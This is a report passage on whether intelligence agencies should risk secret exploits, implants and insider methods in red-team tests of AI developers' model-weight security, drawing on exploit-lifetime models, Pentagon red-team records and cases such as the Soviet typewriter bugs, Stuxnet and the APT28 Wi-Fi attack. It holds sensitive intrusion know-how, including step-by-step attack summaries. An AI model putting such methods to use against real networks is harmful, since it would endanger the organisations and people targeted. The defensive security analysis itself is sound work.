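The stakes, s, vary from year to year. The owner knows today's stakes and how likely various future stakes are, but not when they will come. The best policy is to choose a threshold, T, and use the resource only when the stakes reach it. If G(T) is the average gain in those years and w is a discount factor that makes next year's gains count for a little less, then the value of the resource, V, is:

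V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

The part before the plus sign between the two main terms covers years when the stakes are high enough. The owner collects the gain and keeps whatever value survives the use. The rest covers years of waiting, when the owner collects nothing and keeps whatever value survives on the shelf. Solving for V gives:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) ÷ [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

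Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this by setting each year's stakes with the roll of a fair die, with w at 0.9. If persistence is 0.8 and one use halves the chance of survival, so that stealth is 0.4, the owner should use the resource when the stakes are 3 or higher, and the resource is worth 5.77. If persistence is only 0.1, the owner should use it whatever the stakes, since it will probably be useless next year. High stealth also favours early use, because the owner can expect to use the resource again. Waiting is better when stealth is low, persistence is high and the biggest stakes are rare.

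They think Stuxnet fits the model because there were two reasons to use it soon. It relied on four zero-days at once, so its persistence was probably low, and the United States and Israel, which they assume were behind it, had a great deal at stake in delaying Iran's nuclear programme.

By the formula, using a resource in a test today is better than holding it back if the gain is greater than w(P − S)V. In the die example, this threshold is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.1, so a roll of 3 is enough to justify acting.

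Now suppose the agency uses the same resource in a test with a 5 per cent chance of exposing it (an invented figure). Stealth is then 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76, and the loss falls to about 0.2, a tenth of the loss from the ordinary operation. But if the testers then report the flaw to the product's maker and a patch makes the resource useless, stealth is zero and the loss rises to about 4.2. The agency therefore loses about 20 times as much by disclosing the flaw after the test as it does by risking accidental exposure during it.

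The model is more useful for identifying which factors matter than for calculating an answer. Nobody can reliably estimate the value of reading a foreign ministry's email in a future crisis. The formula also treats resources as independent, although exposing one often endangers others.

A tool's stealth is difficult to estimate because it depends on more than the tool itself. Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that the rate at which a cyberweapon decays depends on the flaw, the means of access, the payload, the attacker and the defender. A tool that would go unnoticed for years at a poorly defended ministry might be found within a week at a company that is watching for it. Smeets also concludes that this decay favours great powers. One likely reason is that they have the resources to keep replacing the tools they lose. If so, the United States can risk losing exploits in tests more easily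 than most of its allies.

### What would one test cost?

An agency can measure its losses in capability-years, each equal to one working capability for one year. In a hypothetical example, if a test has a 5 per cent chance of exposing an exploit that would otherwise last seven more years, the expected loss is 0.05 × 7 = 0.35 capability-years. If the exploit would last only two more years, the expected loss falls to 0.1.

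Seven years is close to RAND's average of 6.9. It can also apply to an old exploit, because Ablon and Bogart's estimate assumes that an exploit's risk of death stays constant as it ages. An exploit that has survived five years would still have 6.9 years left on average.

Other circumstances can change the result by much more than the choice between two years and seven:

- Repetition raises it. Nevo wants quarterly exercises, and four tests in a year with the same exploit would bring the chance of exposure to about 19 per cent and the expected loss to roughly 1.2 capability-years.
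- Sharing raises it further. If ten operations depend on the same method and would all end together, the loss from a single test is 3.5 capability-years.
- Replacement lowers it. If the agency can field an equivalent exploit in six months, it loses half a year of access instead of seven years, and the expected loss is only 0.025.

Some evidence suggests that an agency can often replace an exposed capability. BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, although people in the business told Ablon and Bogart that finding the flaw usually takes longer. Tierney and colleagues assume that an exploit costs between $0.6 million and $1.9 million, based on an exploit buyer's public price list. At the top price, a 5 per cent risk of losing the exploit is an expected loss of about $94,000.

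The same study estimates that the Marine Corps would have to spend between $125 million and $375 million over five years to keep at least five capabilities working at all times. Its scenarios involve developing 100 capabilities in that period. A programme that plans to replace capabilities this often already expects to lose most of them, so it would be odd to refuse every test because one might be lost.

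But price is a poor measure of the loss when an exploit is the only way into an important target. The agency may be able to buy another for $2 million and still miss six months of a rival's communications when it most needs them.

### Which losses can an agency replace?

| Capability | What exposure can end | What replacement takes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-day in a common product | Access to targets that install the patch | Another flaw, then a median of 22 days to build the exploit |
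| Software implant | Operations that share its code or servers | New code, at an assumed four times the cost of an exploit or more |
| Hardware implant method | Every operation that relies on the same alteration | A new design and a new route into the supply chain |
| Recruited person | The person's freedom or life, and the access they gave | A new recruit, if one exists; nothing replaces the person |

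The first two entries come from the RAND studies. The entries for hardware and people are inferred from how such operations work, since no comparable data are public.

A hardware method is hard to replace partly because the agency can't remove an altered circuit board remotely. If a company finds one after a test and its engineers learn what to look for, anyone they tell can open other machines from the same supplier and check them. The agency may have placed those machines years earlier, in offices it can no longer enter.

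The risk to recruited people depends on who would take part in the test. An agency would have no reason to involve its source in a foreign ministry in a test of an American company. The people at risk are those who could help with both spying and testing, such as a technician at an overseas factory who helps the agency alter servers. If the company traced an altered server back to the factory and word got out, the technician might face arrest or execution, and every machine the technician had handled would become suspect. An expected loss of a fraction of a capability-year does not adequately describe a 5 per cent chance that someone dies.

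### What does AI-driven discovery change?

The studies of exploit lifetimes use data from 2022 or earlier, before AI models were very good at finding flaws. Even in September 2025, *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, described the practical impact of frontier AI on hacking as largely incremental. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos have since made that description out of date, so the rediscovery rates in the earlier studies are likely too low for software flaws today.

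The use of similar models is also a reason to expect more overlap. Ablon and Bogart thought overlap was low partly because private and public researchers used different techniques, and they warned that even deeply buried flaws could overlap heavily if everyone searched for them in the same way. An intelligence agency, a software maker and a foreign service come close to doing that when they all use similar models to search the same code.

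Axelrod and Iliev analysed a similar change in 2014, when the market for zero-days was growing. They argued that more searching lowers persistence, so owners should use their exploits sooner and for lower stakes, and expect to gain less from them. As an invented example, suppose AI raises the yearly chance that an exploit becomes unusable from 13.5 per cent to 40 per cent. Its average remaining life falls from 6.9 years to about two, and the expected loss from a test with a 5 per cent chance of exposure falls from about 0.35 capability-years to 0.1.

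Faster patching could have the opposite effect by making the surviving exploits scarcer. How much this matters depends on how many flaws there are to find. Ablon and Bogart could not determine this from their data, because they would see low overlap whether flaws were very common or very hard to find. Withers thinks most modern software is dense with flaws and complex systems contain an effectively inexhaustible number. Defenders may also not be able to afford to run the best models over everything they own, while an attacker can concentrate on one part.

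If Withers is right, an agency with good AI models can easily replace exploits that are exposed, so it has less reason to withhold them. This seems more plausible for sprawling business software than for a small, heavily checked product, such as the core of a well-maintained operating system. AI might remove nearly all the usable flaws from such a product. An agency that still had a working exploit would then have good reason to keep it out of any test.

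AI also speeds up the process by which a capability is discovered and lost. Withers expects it to shorten the time between a break-in and its discovery, and an AI developer can use its own best models to analyze its logs. If the chance of exposure in a test rises from 5 to 15 per cent while the exploit's remaining life falls to two years, the expected loss is 0.3 capability-years, close to the loss with the longer life and lower risk. Agencies don't publish how many of their exploits stop working each year, so outsiders can't tell whether the higher risk or the shorter life has the larger effect.

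Withers acknowledges that better AI defence around the world "may challenge U.S. offensive cyber operations" but expects the American edge to last as long as U.S. operators keep adapting. That may well hold for software, but AI doesn't replace physical access or recruited people. It may also make existing implants easier to find, because many have to communicate with their operators and defenders can look for that traffic.

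### Should an agency spend its best capabilities on an AI developer?

The best case for using secret exploits in a test starts with the fact that a company can't get copied weights back, even if it patches the flaw after an attack. The attackers in RAND's top class would bring secret exploits of their own, and a test without any wouldn't show the company how its defences would cope. By Axelrod and Iliev's reasoning, high stakes justify using a resource that might not survive, and few friendly networks hold anything more valuable than these weights.

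A rival may have found the same flaw, and if the agency withholds its exploit from the developer, both can keep using the flaw. Ablon and Bogart describe the argument that any chance of an adversary finding the same flaw can justify disclosure if the consequences are severe enough. They also list penetration testing, meaning authorised attacks to find weaknesses, among the reasons a government might keep zero-days, so using one in a test would be consistent with the purpose of the stockpile.

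The case against using a secret exploit in a test is that the company may learn very little from it. Ablon and Bogart conclude that a serious attacker can always get an affordable zero-day for almost any target, and they advise defenders to start by assuming that someone has already got in. A company that takes this advice already accepts that its firewall can fail, so it needs to know what happens after a break-in. The agency can find this out by giving the testers a login behind the firewall. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* also notes that even mature cyber commands and intelligence organisations still mainly use known exploits, not zero-days.

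The capability may also already be helping to protect the weights. An implant inside a foreign intelligence service, for example, could provide the first warning that the service has begun to target an AI developer. If the agency exposed that implant in a test, it would lose a source of warning about real theft in exchange for information about a simulated one. The agency would also have to consider that foreign spies might already be inside the company's network and watching the test.

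The US government weighs similar interests in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, an interagency review that decides whether to tell makers about flaws. Lawfare's article argues that if flaws last long enough and are rarely enough rediscovered, a good-faith review would seldom vote to disclose flaws from the NSA's stock. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2017 because AI models find flaws so quickly. It also concerns full disclosure, where the agency loses much more than it would in a test that keeps the flaw secret.

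Which case applies depends on how much the secret capability adds to a test that leaves it out. In another invented example, the full-strength test has a one-in-five chance of revealing a weakness that the restricted test would miss, and fixing that weakness lowers the chance of theft by five percentage points. Including the secret capability therefore lowers the risk of theft by one percentage point on average. If the agency expects to lose 0.35 capability-years by using it, the full-strength test is worth it as long as preventing the theft is worth more than 35 capability-years.

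That is five exploits lasting seven years each, which would cost less than $10 million at the highest price in the Marine Corps study. Their intelligence value could be far greater, but it would have to be enormous to outweigh the theft of a leading model. If ten operations share the method, the break-even point rises to 350 capability-years. Even for an exploit that nothing else depends on, it rises to 700 if the company already expects the attack to succeed, leaving a one-in-a-hundred chance of learning something new.

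An agency should use a secret capability in a test when it could replace the capability, when few other operations depend on it, and when the result could change what the company does. A zero-day in a mail server could meet these conditions if the testers want to know whether the company would notice an attack it has no signature for. The agency should hold the capability back when exposure could get someone killed or end a whole family of operations, or when everyone already knows the attack would work. The decision is hardest for a hardware method, because it may be the attack the company knows least about and its loss may do the agency the most harm.

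## Have government red teams held back in past tests?

At least one government red team used much less than it had, but most of the public evidence is about teams that had little to hold back. US military red teams have worked for years well below the level of a top foreign state. The officials who oversee them mostly blame shortages of skilled people, money and time, along with exercise rules that forbid serious damage, and seldom mention secrecy. Secrecy may still matter, because a red team can lack a tool that another part of the government owns and doesn't share.

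### Eligible Receiver 97

In June 1997 an NSA red team played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba in a Pentagon exercise called Eligible Receiver 97. Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, reconstructs the exercise's design from declassified documents and an earlier history. In the scenario, the three states wanted to force the US government to change its policies towards them. The hackers first went after civilian infrastructure, especially the power grids and emergency phone lines of eight American cities. Then they attacked the telephone, fax and computer networks of US Pacific Command and the Pentagon, so that generals would struggle to see what was happening. The exercise also included physical attacks, such as role players hijacking a ship.

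The red team used off-the-shelf equipment and tools commonly available on the internet. It showed that it could compromise civilian infrastructure networks, and it got far enough into Defense Department networks to seriously degrade military command and control. Keith Abernethy, who chose the team's targets, said in a video made after the exercise that the defenders were "on the run by the third day". Abernethy added that "we only played about 30% of what we could have".

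This is the most direct public testimony that a government red team held back, but Martelle gives no reason for the limit, and some of the released documents are heavily redacted. It isn't clear whether the 30 per cent refers to tools, targets or planned attacks. NSA may have been protecting its methods, or it may have wanted to play North Korea and Iran realistically. It may also have wanted to show that an enemy needed nothing special to do this much damage, or the team may have stopped because it was already winning.

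Despite the limit, the exercise shocked decision-makers, and partly as a result, the Pentagon set up its first joint cyber command in December 1998.

### Downloadable tools were still enough in 2013

The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, reported in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) that red teams with attack tools downloaded from the internet were "very successful at defeating our systems". Small teams working for a short time typically caused so much disruption that organisers had to restart the exercise without the cyberattack.

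The board sorted attackers into six tiers:

| Tier | Who | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| I | Amateurs | Run malicious code that other people wrote |
| II | More experienced attackers | Write their own tools for publicly known flaws |
| III | Skilled data thieves | Find and use unknown flaws, often to steal data for sale |
| IV | Organised criminal or state teams | Do the same with more people, money and technical skill |
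| V | States | Create new flaws by tampering with products during design, manufacture or delivery |
| VI | States | Combine hacking with spies, bribery, physical access and military force, in many operations at once |

The board placed only a few countries, such as the United States, China and Russia, in the top two tiers. Tier VI is close to what RAND later called OC5. A red team that relies on downloaded tools works at Tier I or II.

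Testing with downloaded tools is more realistic than it sounds. The board points out that top-tier attackers use the simplest method that will work, partly to hide among ordinary hackers and partly to avoid exposing their better techniques. Russia would probably also have used downloaded tools against a network they could breach, so a red team's limits start to matter when simple methods fail.

The board also warned that most US nuclear systems had not been assessed as a whole, from end to end, against a Tier V or VI attack. A 2007 Air Force study had covered parts of the problem for land-based missiles. Few things matter more to the Pentagon than its nuclear forces, yet most had not received such a test, even though it regularly checked their reliability and readiness. This is a reason to doubt that the value of model weights would guarantee a full-strength test.

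### What the Pentagon's testers have found since

The office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks whether weapons and networks work in realistic conditions. It also pays for red teams to attack military commands during exercises, and it describes the results in a public report for each fiscal year.

DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* chapter for 2016 described red teams as overstretched. Demand for them had more than doubled in seven years, and many of the best operators had left for private companies. Even so, teams playing attackers of moderate or lower capability routinely got into military networks and worked there undetected for long periods.

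Two years later the defenders had improved. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* for 2018 reports more cases in which red teams had trouble getting in or keeping their access. The office wrote that the teams lacked the time and money to develop new tools. One Army team took part in more than 200 events that year, and no red team was available for several assessments.

DOT&E reported in *FY19 Cybersecurity* that several red teams imitated foreign malware and techniques well, but most worked at a moderate level or below, and "none can routinely operate at the advanced nation-state level". Several teams had lost so much skill that DOT&E could no longer use them effectively. It blamed a lack of expertise and resources. That year it also monitored more than 60 cyber tests of military equipment and found that most simulated an attacker much weaker than an advanced state.

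In 2021 the office compared intelligence reports on foreign attackers with what red teams could do. According to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program*, the most frequent gaps were too little time on the network, limited toolsets, weak techniques, unrealistic rules and a failure to plan a whole campaign. The 2022 chapter, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, repeats most of this list and calls the gap "large". It also reports that at two or more commands, red teams could not break in or move around even after being given access to the network. This reflected well on the defenders, but it didn't show how they would have fared against a stronger attacker.

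The teams were still short of staff in 2023 and had no steady supply of advanced tools, according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for that year. One of the office's projects was a way to change the signatures of red-team software so that virus scanners would not recognise it. Serious attackers do this routinely, which gives some idea of how far the teams' tools were behind a state's. Bertuca (2025), in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, reports that the office's account of 2024 again described shortages of facilities, tools and expertise.

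The latest account, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026), covers more than 70 assessments. It reports that red teams are finding it harder to gain and keep access, and need more resources. Military commands remained cautious and allowed only "controlled, low-impact effects".

Commands have restricted red teams in this way throughout the period, mainly because a successful attack can ruin the rest of an exercise. An AI developer would have less reason to restrict a red team, because the rules mostly limit what a team may damage once inside, and a thief can copy model weights without damaging anything. The developer could replace the weights with a dummy file and let the team try to steal it.

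### Giving teams more time

In most exercises, a red team has one or two weeks. In 2013 the operational test office and US Pacific Command agreed that a single yearly test was not enough, and the office began organising much longer campaigns, which it now calls persistent cyberspace operations. The team spends months studying a network from the outside and looking for a way to get in undetected. Once inside, it gains higher privileges and spreads to other systems. When an exercise begins, it hands its access to the red team playing the enemy.

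DOT&E says that by 2016 these teams had found serious weaknesses that more than ten years of short exercises had missed. It credits the longer campaigns and doesn't mention secret tools. If that is the whole explanation, part of the gap between red teams and foreign states comes from the length of campaigns rather than from secrecy.

But long campaigns need a lot of people. In 2021 the office paid for campaigns at six commands, but it had so few planners and operators that DOT&E called the campaigns more "part-time" than persistent. A more ambitious campaign in 2023 lasted about six months, and three red teams worked in several regions with targets based on intelligence about real attackers. In 2025 there were six campaigns, and teams used their access at some commands to attack others elsewhere in the world.

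Even the six-month campaign is short compared with an OC5 operation, which can take years. Nevo's quarterly exercises could give a team at most three months each, unless the company let the team keep its access from one exercise to the next.

### Getting permission from cloud companies

The Pentagon has moved many important missions and much classified data to commercial clouds. As of 2021, its contracts did not let it test the infrastructure the cloud companies owned, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office. Several contractors offered to let military testers work alongside their own red teams. The office welcomed this as a first step but did not consider it equal to an independent test.

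Progress since then has been slow. In 2022, the office was planning assessments with Amazon Web Services. By 2023, both the Pentagon's main cloud contracts and a new law required realistic tests, but DOT&E reported that limited access had prevented independent ones. The director's introduction to DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* again names commercial clouds as a challenge, although the *2024 Executive Summary* marks a cloud-testing plan required by Congress as complete. A list of DOT&E reports includes a June 2024 assessment of Oracle's cloud, but the title doesn't show how strong the simulated attackers were or whether they could access the systems that Oracle reserves for itself.

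A test of an AI developer could easily run into the same problem. Many developers rent computing from cloud companies, so a developer can agree to an attack on its own accounts and software but not on the cloud company's machines. A foreign state would attack either. Unless the cloud company also agreed, the test would leave out part of the route to the weights, even if NSA were willing to use every tool it has.

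### Were the teams unable, or did someone withhold the tools?

A red team might use weak methods for several reasons:

- It lacks the people, skill or time to do better.
- The rules of the exercise forbid stronger attacks.
- Another part of the government has better tools but doesn't normally share them with red teams.
- Someone decides to keep a particular tool out of a particular test.

The operational test office documents the shortages and the rules in detail. Its complaint about limited toolsets is harder to interpret. Nobody may have paid for better tools, or the agencies that own them may have refused to lend them, and the team would look equally weak to the office in both cases.

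The way the Pentagon organises its red teams suggests that most of them lack access to the best tools. In 2019 the office relied on teams that NSA had certified but the armed services owned. NSA ran only one of the eight certified teams on the office's list. Military cyberspace operations are also split among almost 440 organisations with about 61,000 staff, according to GAO (2025), the auditing agency of the US Congress. Working for one of these organisations doesn't entitle anyone to another's exploits, least of all those in a compartment such as Sentry Eagle's.

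DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons testing office, wrote in 2023 that it would need wider access to specialised programmes to assess some new offensive capabilities. It said it was working on this with the Pentagon office that manages "special access programs", the military's term for compartments. If the people who evaluate a cyberweapon aren't automatically told about it, a service red team attacking a headquarters is even less likely to be given it.

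The office's own method creates another barrier. Its teams tell a network's owner exactly how they got in, help fix the problem and later return to check the repair. DOT&E calls this "full disclosure", and an agency that lent a secret exploit to such a test would lose it.

This evidence makes exclusion by default more likely than a series of deliberate refusals. An agency doesn't have to turn anyone down if the red team never learns that a tool exists. This matters for AI developers because more staff and longer tests would help a team that lacks ability, but would not give it a compartmented exploit, which someone senior would have to decide to release.

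Some kinds of evidence could separate inability from withholding:

| Evidence | Expected if teams lack ability | Expected if agencies withhold tools | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results after an increase in money and staff | Teams keep getting stronger | Teams improve, then stall below the top level | The Pentagon funded more expertise in 2020 and the gap was still large in 2022, but skilled staff were also leaving |
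| Performance of NSA's own red team | Stronger than the service teams | Also limited to public tools | Only Eligible Receiver 97; the 2019 verdict concerns service-owned teams |
| Requests to borrow tools | Few requests, or nothing suitable to lend | Refusals on file | Nothing |
| Exploits used on a closed test range | The same as on a live network | Better than on a live network | Nothing |

NSA's own red team would be the most informative case because the agency has non-public tools. If that team also used only public methods against well-defended networks, lack of skill would be an unlikely reason.

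The office's silence about withholding is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. The office could hardly reveal in an unclassified report that an agency had kept back a particular exploit, and it says it has more detailed classified findings. In both 2022 and 2023 it did complain about a different kind of secrecy, writing that the high classification of intelligence on foreign attackers kept teams from imitating them fully. An agency that knows how a foreign service breaks into networks may not tell a red team, because sharing the technique could reveal how the agency learned of it. Protecting sources and methods therefore weakens tests even where no American exploit is involved.

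But withholding can't explain everything, such as why several teams lost so much skill that the office stopped using them effectively, or why longer campaigns found weaknesses that short ones had missed. If NSA gave the service teams all its tools, some teams would probably use them badly and get caught, which would expose the tools for little benefit.

The explanations may soon be easier to tell apart, because red teams can now use AI models to find their own zero-days. The 2025 report covers the year ending in September 2025, when the office was still planning to give red teams AI-enhanced tools. If later reports still describe limited toolsets, a shortage of skilled exploit writers will be a less convincing explanation.

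### Have offensive units ever joined a friendly test?

The closest thing to a counter-example is the Advanced Cyber Opposing Force, which the operational test office (DOT&E) had created by 2016. It was meant to add "more advanced nation-state capabilities" to ordinary red teams by letting developers of advanced cyber capabilities help plan and carry out long campaigns. Some of these developers may well have built tools for real operations. But DOT&E doesn't say that they brought those tools, and a developer can teach a red team how a state attacker thinks without handing over an exploit. In 2018 the office described the group as a source of expertise and new red-team tools. By 2022 the group was drawing on universities and private companies as well as government teams and national laboratories, which makes it an unlikely channel for compartmented exploits.

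Offensive tools do appear in another kind of friendly test, which evaluates the tools themselves. In 2025 the office assessed systems from several developers, including a special-projects group at Cyber Command. The advanced team has played the opponent in such tests. The tests began because military commanders had little confidence in tools that nobody had tried in realistic conditions. When the office arranged trials against a thinking opponent in 2016, the results "differed greatly" from those in the laboratory.

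The Pentagon is willing to use offensive tools in front of its own testers to learn whether the tools work, but it hasn't publicly reported using them to test a friendly network's defences. An attack on a well-defended network could test both, but the attackers would have to accept that the defenders might learn how to spot the tool.

Nuclear command and control is the most likely exception, if there has been one. The office took part in classified assessments of these systems in 2018 and 2019, and the advanced team supported the 2019 work. Senior officials heard the results and paid much more attention to the problem afterwards. These assessments may have filled some of the gap the Defense Science Board described in 2013. The public summaries don't include the testers' methods.

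No allied government is publicly known to have used secret exploits in a friendly test either. DOT&E has assessed several networks that American forces share with partner countries. In 2019 it found that most such networks had no assigned security provider and that most lacked the sensors a provider would need, so a red team would have had little reason to risk a secret exploit on them.

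## What can states do with physical access that commercial tests do not reproduce?

States can tamper with equipment before the target receives it. They can also recruit someone who already has a good reason to be on the premises, and wait years for the result. Commercial testers usually get a few days and start from outside the building. This matters for AI developers because, if RAND's scores are roughly right, physical access and people account for most of a top state's lead over a criminal gang.

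The published cases are a skewed sample, since operations mostly become public when they fail or leak.

### Soviet bugs in American typewriters

For about eight years, Soviet intelligence could read some of what American diplomats in Moscow typed. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012) describes how an NSA project called GUNMAN discovered this. Sixteen IBM Selectric typewriters contained bugs, 13 at the Moscow embassy and three at the Leningrad consulate.

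A Selectric prints with a ball that turns and tilts to bring the right character to the ribbon. Small metal arms control the ball, and each character moves them in its own combination. Soviet technicians fitted arms with magnets in their tips, and hid a magnetic sensor and a transmitter inside a metal bar that ran the length of the machine. The implant turned each keystroke into a four-bit code, stored up to eight codes and sent them to a nearby listening post in a short radio burst. Four bits allow only 16 codes, so some characters had to share a code, and the listeners would have used probabilities to recover the text.

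NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could install the implant in half an hour. Soviet intelligence most likely installed it while the typewriters were passing through customs, so nobody had to break into the embassy.

American inspectors had several chances to find the bugs:

- Much of their equipment dated from the 1950s, and the bursts ended before it could register them.
- The bugs transmitted in the same frequency band as Soviet television, which hid the signal.
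- Soviet operators could switch the bugs off by remote control while an inspection team was in the area.
- In 1978 a technician x-rayed typewriters, but only around the motor and power switch. The bugs of that period ran on batteries, so those parts looked normal.
- Inspectors found an antenna in the embassy chimney the same year and never worked out what it was for.

NSA started looking only because an ally had found a Soviet implant in its own embassy and warned the agency in 1983. Crypto Museum identifies the ally as France and the bugged machine as a teleprinter. NSA's analysts examined the implant and assumed that the Soviet Union would not have built something so elaborate for a single target.

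In the spring of 1984, NSA replaced most of the Moscow embassy's electronic equipment, told the staff it was an upgrade, and took about 11 tons of old machines home. Around 25 people searched them, six days a week. On 23 July a technician noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch and x-rayed the whole machine. The next morning the engineers argued about whether the technician had found a bug or some memory that IBM had added. The technician won a $5,000 prize for the find and attributed it to luck. Six of the 44 typewriters in that shipment had bugs, and inspectors who now knew what to look for found ten more bugged machines outside it.

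The Defense Science Board thought the implants would probably not have been found without the ally's tip. That seems right, because the search took a lot of work even with the tip. A company that passes a routine sweep for bugs therefore learns little about whether it has implants of this quality.

### How Stuxnet reportedly reached Natanz

The control systems at Iran's Natanz plant had no internet connection, so somebody had to carry Stuxnet in. Journalists have published two accounts of who carried it.

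In 2019, Yahoo News reported that the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had recruited an Iranian engineer on behalf of the CIA and Israel's Mossad, according to Dark Reading's *Iranian 'Mole' Carried Stuxnet to Iranian Nuclear Facility*. The engineer posed as a mechanic from a cover company, gathered information that helped Stuxnet's developers, and then either plugged in a USB drive or infected the computer of someone who programmed the control systems.

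In 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant named a different person, Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer who did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife. The newspaper based this on conversations with dozens of people, 19 of them from the Dutch intelligence services, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024). AIVD recruited van Sabben in 2005, two years before the sabotage.

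The second version is more extensively reported, but parts of it are uncertain. Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024) reports that neither van Sabben nor AIVD knew the operation's specifics. In Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation*, the researcher Wouter Scherpenisse cautions that nobody can say for certain that AIVD took an active part. Both versions concern the first delivery. Contractors later carried Stuxnet in on flash drives, in 2009 and 2010, so it probably got in by more than one route.

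A commercial tester can pose as a maintenance worker for an afternoon, but van Sabben, if de Volkskrant is right, had a real business, real relatives in the country and two years to prepare. A courier who did not know about the operation could also have revealed little if guards had questioned him.

### Intercepting equipment on its way to the buyer

The NSA has had its own staff for physical operations. The Intercept's *Tailored Access Operations 2007* (2019) reproduces slides describing a branch of the agency's hacking unit that ran "physical access (off-net) operations" and built implants for isolated or complex networks. The branch worked closely with the FBI and with agencies that run human spies, and it had an expeditionary arm that operated worldwide. One of its divisions made firmware (the low-level software built into a device) that operators could install over a network or "by physical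 interdiction", which means getting hold of the device before the buyer does.

A 2010 NSA newsletter, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes how staff diverted shipments of network equipment to a secret location, opened the boxes, fitted implants, resealed the boxes and sent them on. In December 2013, Der Spiegel published an internal NSA catalogue of implants and their prices, which included hardware hidden in USB plugs and monitor cables.

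These documents are old, and they contain more evidence of what NSA could do than of how often it succeeded. But they show that the agency could repeat for many targets what Soviet customs had done to 16 typewriters.

The leaked NSA draft on Sentry Eagle put supply-chain techniques in the Sentry Osprey compartment and the details of physical operations in Sentry Hawk. A red team that wanted to intercept a server and install an implant might therefore need briefings on both compartments.

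### Wi-Fi attacks, first from a car and then from abroad

Some operations only need a radio within range of the target. According to TechSpot's *Novel Russian hacking method daisy chains Wi-Fi*, Dutch officials caught Russian spies in 2018 trying to get into the Wi-Fi of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, with equipment hidden in the trunk of a car. The Dutch government expelled four men who were travelling on diplomatic passports. It said one of their laptops had also been used in Switzerland, Malaysia and Brazil, so catching the men also exposed earlier trips.

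By early 2022, Russian hackers had found a way to do this without travelling. TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'* (2024) summarises an investigation by the security company Volexity, whose client was an organisation in Washington, D.C. Volexity attributed the attack to the group known as Fancy Bear or APT28. It went roughly like this:

1. The hackers guessed the passwords of three employees, but the organisation's public services also asked for a second form of identification.
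2. The office Wi-Fi accepted the same passwords without a second check, though only from someone within range.
3. The hackers broke into at least one other organisation nearby and looked for a computer that had both a network cable and a Wi-Fi adapter.
4. They used that computer's adapter to join the target's Wi-Fi.

The defenders thought they had dealt with the problem, but about a month later the hackers came back through the guest Wi-Fi. It was supposed to be separate from the internal network, but one machine could reach both.

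SecurityWeek's *Russian Cyberspies Hacked Building Across Street From Target for Wi-Fi Attack* quotes Volexity's view that this "effectively amounts to a close access operation" without the risk of arrest. That seems right for radio attacks. A state now has less reason to send a team in a car, and a company can't rely on guards to notice one. But the method depended on Wi-Fi that required only a password and gave access to useful systems. It wouldn't have reached a wired-only network with no outside connection, and a hacker abroad can't use a neighbour's laptop to swap a part inside a server.

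Commercial testers can reproduce most of the nearest-neighbor attack. They aren't allowed to hack the company across the street, but they can rent a room there, put a laptop in it and continue the test as if they had hacked the company. Testers call this kind of head start a leg-up. It doesn't reveal any secrets, and an AI developer could ask for it now. The developer's city offices probably need this test more than a data centre surrounded by fields does.

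### What commercial testers do, and how two of them ended up in jail

In a typical physical test, a small team follows an employee through a door (tailgating), copies an access badge with a concealed reader, or slips a latch. Once inside, the testers may plug in a small computer that lets colleagues connect from outside. They carry a letter of authorisation in case someone stops them.

Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn had such a letter when they entered the Dallas County courthouse in Iowa in the early hours of 11 September 2019. They worked for the security company Coalfire, which the state's court administration had hired. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020), the terms allowed them to impersonate staff and contractors, tailgate employees and enter restricted areas, but not to force doors open, tamper with alarms or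 enter areas that required protective equipment.

The testers said they had found a door unlocked, closed it, and then worked the lock by sliding a plastic cutting board through a crack. When an alarm went off, they waited for the police, as their procedure required. The deputies read the letter, phoned some of the officials it listed and seemed satisfied. Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived and decided that using the cutting board counted as forcing a door. He also accused the testers of trying to turn off the alarm, which Coalfire denied. One official listed in the letter didn't answer the phone, and another didn't believe the testers had permission for a physical break-in.

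DeMercurio and Wynn spent nearly 24 hours in jail before their release on $100,000 bail. Prosecutors charged them with felony burglary, reduced the charge to trespass and dropped it in January 2020. The two testers settled their lawsuit for $600,000 on 21 January 2026, according to a statement by their lawyer, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026).

The underlying dispute was about who could authorise the test. Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that the company had assumed the state controlled the courthouse, when the state owned some things and the county owned others. According to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026), Leonard insisted that only the sheriff could authorise such a test. The settlement compensated the testers, but it wasn't a court ruling on that question.

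Secrecy had made things worse. The court officials didn't want Coalfire to warn the police, because a warning might have spoiled the test, and didn't warn the police themselves. McAndrew said Coalfire would probably insist on telling law enforcement in future tests of public bodies. This is sensible, especially where guards carry guns, but each extra person who knows about a test makes it more likely that the people it is meant to surprise will find out.

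### State operations and commercial tests compared

| | State operation | Commercial test |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About eight years for the typewriters; two from van Sabben's recruitment to the sabotage | Usually a few days on site |
| Supply-chain reach | Customs, shipping and possibly the factory | Usually none; the test starts after delivery |
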